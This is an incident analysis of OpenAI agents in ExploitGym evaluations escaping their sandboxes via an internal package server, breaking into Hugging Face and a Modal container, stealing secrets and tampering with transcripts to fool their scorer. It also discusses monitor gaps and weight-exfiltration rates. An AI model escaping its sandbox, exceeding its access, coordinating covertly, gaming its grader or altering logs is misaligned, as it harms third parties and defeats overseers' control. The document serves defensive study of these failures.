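The agents' sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could install software from a package server inside the company. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on this server asking other agents for a missing file. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

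At about that time, an internal team at OpenAI noticed an agent using the message board, as well as some forbidden internet access. This was the earliest human warning, about six weeks before the intrusion. But when a later alarm came in July, the people who led the response did not know about the message board or what it meant.

On the evening of 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the package server. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find open ones. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

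The detector had worked and the responders had found the right cause, but the decision was wrong. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, but an alert traced to a hacking test is easy to explain as harmless, since agents in such a test are supposed to attack things. A security team that accepts this explanation will dismiss the alerts that matter along with the harmless ones. To tell them apart, it would have to check whether the agents were attacking their assigned target or something else.

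The agents then overloaded the package server, which went down late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found an unauthorised administrator account and scripts that let agents run commands on the server. They took the server offline that day, nine days after the agents gained administrator rights. Outages are an unreliable way to detect intrusions, because agents that had used the server less heavily might have kept their access for longer.

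OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator rights, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a post from the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI uses the stronger "should have".

### From internet access to containment

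Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, agents regained internet access by exploiting further flaws in the package server. The next day, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI mentions no alert from the blocked attempt, although an agent in an isolated sandbox would ordinarily have no reason to try this.

On 9 July, agents also broke into a container that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company. They used it to run commands, relay traffic and prepare the attack on Hugging Face. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The agents got this outside compute without opening an account or paying, so identity checks and fraud controls had nothing to examine. OpenAI does not list running a model among the agents' uses of the container. According to Wijk and colleagues, Hugging Face got the agents locked out of the container by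 contacting Modal on 13 July.

The intrusion into Hugging Face itself began on 11 July. The attack ended two days after Hugging Face detected it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, so it must have detected the attack at about the time the intrusion began. The company said its own AI was integral to detecting and investigating the breach, according to Scientific American.

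Fortune (2026) reports that the agents that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Failed actions are useful warnings, but Hugging Face pointed out that agents also give defenders more evidence to interpret. The attack had slowed before the lockout. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

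Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in the systems that manage accounts and permissions. The investigation led to an outside storage account where the agents had left files, and on 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own evidence included the name of OpenAI's package server, so the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

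OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public notice that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026) reported that OpenAI apparently hadn't known about the outside attack until Hugging Face disclosed it. Both accounts can be right, because the alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which the company treats as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, that alert presumably wouldn't have gone off.

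The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, took control of a machine outside their container, and created a new administrator account. In a separate run that day, agents on another internal model found key material that the earlier activity had left behind and used it to make themselves administrators, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. A developer that has stopped one group of agents therefore still has to find and cancel anything they left behind that other agents could use.

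### What could leave in eleven days?

The agents had internet access for about eleven days before the alert that led to their discovery. If the same delay applied to a copy of the weights, the transfer could be very slow and still finish:

rate = 8 trillion bits ÷ 950,400 seconds ≈ 8.4 megabits per second

A one-terabyte model could be copied out in eleven days at a steady 8.4 megabits per second, about the rate of two high-definition video streams. Compressing the weights 14-fold first would reduce the required rate to 0.6 megabits per second. A cap of 50 gigabytes a day would prevent the uncompressed copy from getting out in that time, since it would allow only 550 gigabytes through, but the compressed copy, at about 71 gigabytes, could still get out.

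If staff instead stopped the transfer within an hour, as OpenAI now aims to do for the most severe alerts, only 3.8 gigabytes would leave at 8.4 megabits per second. Sending the whole terabyte in that hour would require more than two gigabits per second, a rate that is much easier to block or notice. The five and a half hours between alert and shutdown on 19 July would also have been long enough for the two-terabyte transfer in the earlier example.

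These figures measure the delay, but they don't show what the agents could reach. The largest file whose size OpenAI gives is 731 megabytes, and the agents were downloading it into OpenAI's systems from outside. Neither the amount nor the destination of outgoing data triggered any of the alerts in OpenAI's timeline, so the incident provides no evidence that a large outgoing transfer would have triggered one.

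### How long did each discovery take?

The table adds two cases from other companies. For the OpenAI case, the delays run from the first date the company gives to the date somebody noticed.

| Event | Began | How it came to light | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave messages for one another | 12 May | An internal team saw an agent doing it around 26 May | About 2 weeks |
| They gain administrator rights on the package server | 26 June | Responders investigated an outage on 5 July | 9 days |
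| They regain internet access | 8 July | An alert about account activity on 19 July led to an investigation | 11 days |
| They break into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face detected it on its own systems | Probably less than a day |
| The same intrusion, as seen from OpenAI | 11 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's agents have unintended internet access during evaluations | Before OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI's case | No alarm at the time |
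| A Qwen model at Cohere tries to upload a test file | During an evaluation | The sandbox's network block stopped it | None |

The table flatters detection, because it can include only incidents that somebody eventually found.

Hugging Face noticed the activity within about a day, while OpenAI took nine days to connect it with its own agents. Detection was easier for Hugging Face in one respect, because nobody was supposed to be running those commands on its servers, whereas similar commands were part of OpenAI's test. That doesn't excuse the delay, but it suggests that developers should expect their ordinary security alarms to work worst during their own cyber evaluations.

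OpenAI says its reasoning monitors weren't running on the evaluations in this incident. Anthropic's monitoring had the same gap. Evaluations of dangerous skills therefore got less monitoring than employees' everyday use of agents, even though developers deliberately ask models to use those skills as fully as they can during these evaluations.

The Cohere case, reported in October 2026, is the only one in the table where a control stopped the attempt outright. According to the model's visible reasoning, it used no tools, but the network recorded an attempted upload. A monitor that relied on the reasoning could therefore have passed the session as harmless.

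This case is limited evidence. The mismatch may not have been deliberate, since a model confused about its tools could also produce it. Cohere has a possible conflict of interest because it sells models that compete with Alibaba's Qwen. One blocked upload also can't show how often such a block would work. Still, the case supports keeping network logs to check what a model writes about its own actions.

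### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

After OpenAI's disclosure, some commentators asked the company to show that its agents hadn't also copied a model to a computer elsewhere. OpenAI hasn't given an explicit answer in its first notice, its technical report or the accompanying post. It says the incident didn't affect customer data or the function and availability of its products, but that statement doesn't cover weights. Wijk and colleagues didn't set out to settle the question. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach, and their period ended on 13 July, six days before agents took control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

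The best argument that the agents didn't copy any weights out is that the weights were probably on inference servers, separate from the sandboxes the agents broke out of. OpenAI says the research cluster where agents gained full administrator access supported its virtual machines, which is consistent with this. To reach the weights from there, the agents would have had to get past further defences, and each step could have raised another alarm.

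The agents' motives also suggest that they weren't trying to copy their weights. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how ExploitGym was scored, whereas OpenAI said in its July notice that they were looking for the solutions. A copy of the weights would have helped with neither. However, some agents had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group later, which weakens this argument.

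Storing weights on separate machines protects them only while the agents lack credentials for those machines. On 19 July, agents read hundreds of secrets and tested what some of the stolen credentials allowed them to do. OpenAI hasn't said whether any of those credentials gave access to stored weights. After the incident, it removed copies of the research model's weights from what it calls their "original research locations". An outsider can't tell from the published account whether agents could have reached those copies.

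On this evidence, it seems unlikely that the agents copied their own weights, but confirming that they didn't would take more than searching their transcripts for suspicious words.

OpenAI would first need a complete list of where the weights of the models involved were stored. This may be hard to compile, since the company reported that it had shut down all workloads using the research model's family by 23 July, then found another little-used version on 29 July. For each location, investigators would need a log of every read since at least 26 May, when agents first reached the internet, and would have to match each read to an approved purpose. They would also have to find out which systems each stolen credential could open, and whether anyone had used it there.

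Network records could provide an independent check. If all the machines that held the weights together sent out less data than the smallest usable copy contains, no complete copy could have left over the network. A one-terabyte model compressed 14-fold would be about 71 gigabytes, or 1.3 gigabytes a day over the 55 days from 26 May to 20 July. A busy inference server sends far more than this in ordinary answers, so the check would work best for stored copies and for the research model, which only a few employees used.

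Investigators should also look for calls to OpenAI's inference servers from copies of the agents' loop software running outside the company. Finally, someone outside OpenAI would have to see enough of the evidence to confirm the result. A published summary could state which dates and systems the investigation covered without revealing details that would help an attacker.

### Could the agents have altered the records?

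Detection depends on logs, and Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with theirs. The agents believed that ExploitGym's scorer would read their transcripts for signs of cheating. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents succeeded in altering parts of the record, so that it showed a different command from the one the agent had run.

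OpenAI, however, says that none of the observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool use affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the altered transcripts came from OpenAI. They could both be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, but neither side says whether this was the case. OpenAI's statement also doesn't cover any attempts OpenAI missed.

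The tampering that Wijk and colleagues found was limited to small, obvious tests, and the same transcripts showed the agents preparing it. The agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and where they explained their motive, it was to fool the automated scorer, not a person. A monitor that read the whole transcript would have had several chances to notice. The investigators looked for subtler tampering and found none, but they acknowledge that successful tampering might leave no trace in the transcript.

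On 19 July, the agents read secrets that included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that they used these to change or disable anything. But a company that wants to rely on its logs after such a theft has to show that the stolen credentials couldn't have been used to alter them. The investigators also couldn't rule out that messages on the message board had been edited after they were posted, because the copy they analysed dates from 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights on the cluster behind it.

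The investigation had other limits. The three researchers had six days at OpenAI to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. That was too much to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, do much of the analysis. It made mistakes that they sometimes took a while to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The researchers saw no sign that it had lied to them but weren't confident they would have noticed.

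OpenAI supplied the data and could remove non-public information from the published report. The researchers say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They estimate that their data contained a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. That is ample for understanding how about 1,200 agents came to cooperate and why about 700 of them joined the attack, but not for ruling out that a single agent tried to copy its own weights.

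### What OpenAI changed

Some of OpenAI's changes close the route that the agents used. OpenAI removed the package server from its research sandboxes and is restricting outgoing connections to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a store of cached pages that some tasks need. Separate layers at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster enforce these limits, so a flaw in one layer shouldn't be enough for an agent to get out.

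OpenAI is also trying to prevent workloads from changing their own network boundaries. On 19 July, agents used stolen credentials to create new public entry points into part of its infrastructure. If only a few people can make such changes, an attempt by anyone or anything else will be blocked and will also be a clear sign of a problem. The company is setting the same minimum level of monitoring for accounts, networks and the systems that control them, which should leave fewer research areas with weaker coverage.

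OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors on all reinforcement learning training and on all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers all tool use. This addresses the gap in July. OpenAI says the monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. If so, the warning would have come at least nine days before the actual alert.

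That estimate deserves some caution. For its review, OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and a detector adjusted to a known case should do well on that case. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate for the test and doesn't show how well the monitors would detect a different kind of attempt.

The company also found that the filters it uses for customers would have flagged the agents' work in ExploitGym as unsafe. But these filters are meant to flag hacking, which every ExploitGym run involves, so they could also have flagged an agent that stayed within its task. The result for OpenAI's auto-review system, in which a second model examines actions that need extra permissions, is more relevant. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run the company tested.

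The incident also suggests that a developer with too few reviewers could first review long runs on unsolved tasks, and could end such runs sooner. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join.

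On 27 June, staff had an accurate alert and let the run continue, so better detectors wouldn't have changed the decision. OpenAI is therefore writing rules on which signals staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents. The rules will also name who can stop a run and who must approve a restart. New software is meant to let responders halt every evaluation of a given type at once, without searching for individual runs. The company could test these rules in unannounced drills by giving on-call staff a port-sweep alert that leads back to a hacking evaluation and timing how long they take to pause the evaluation.
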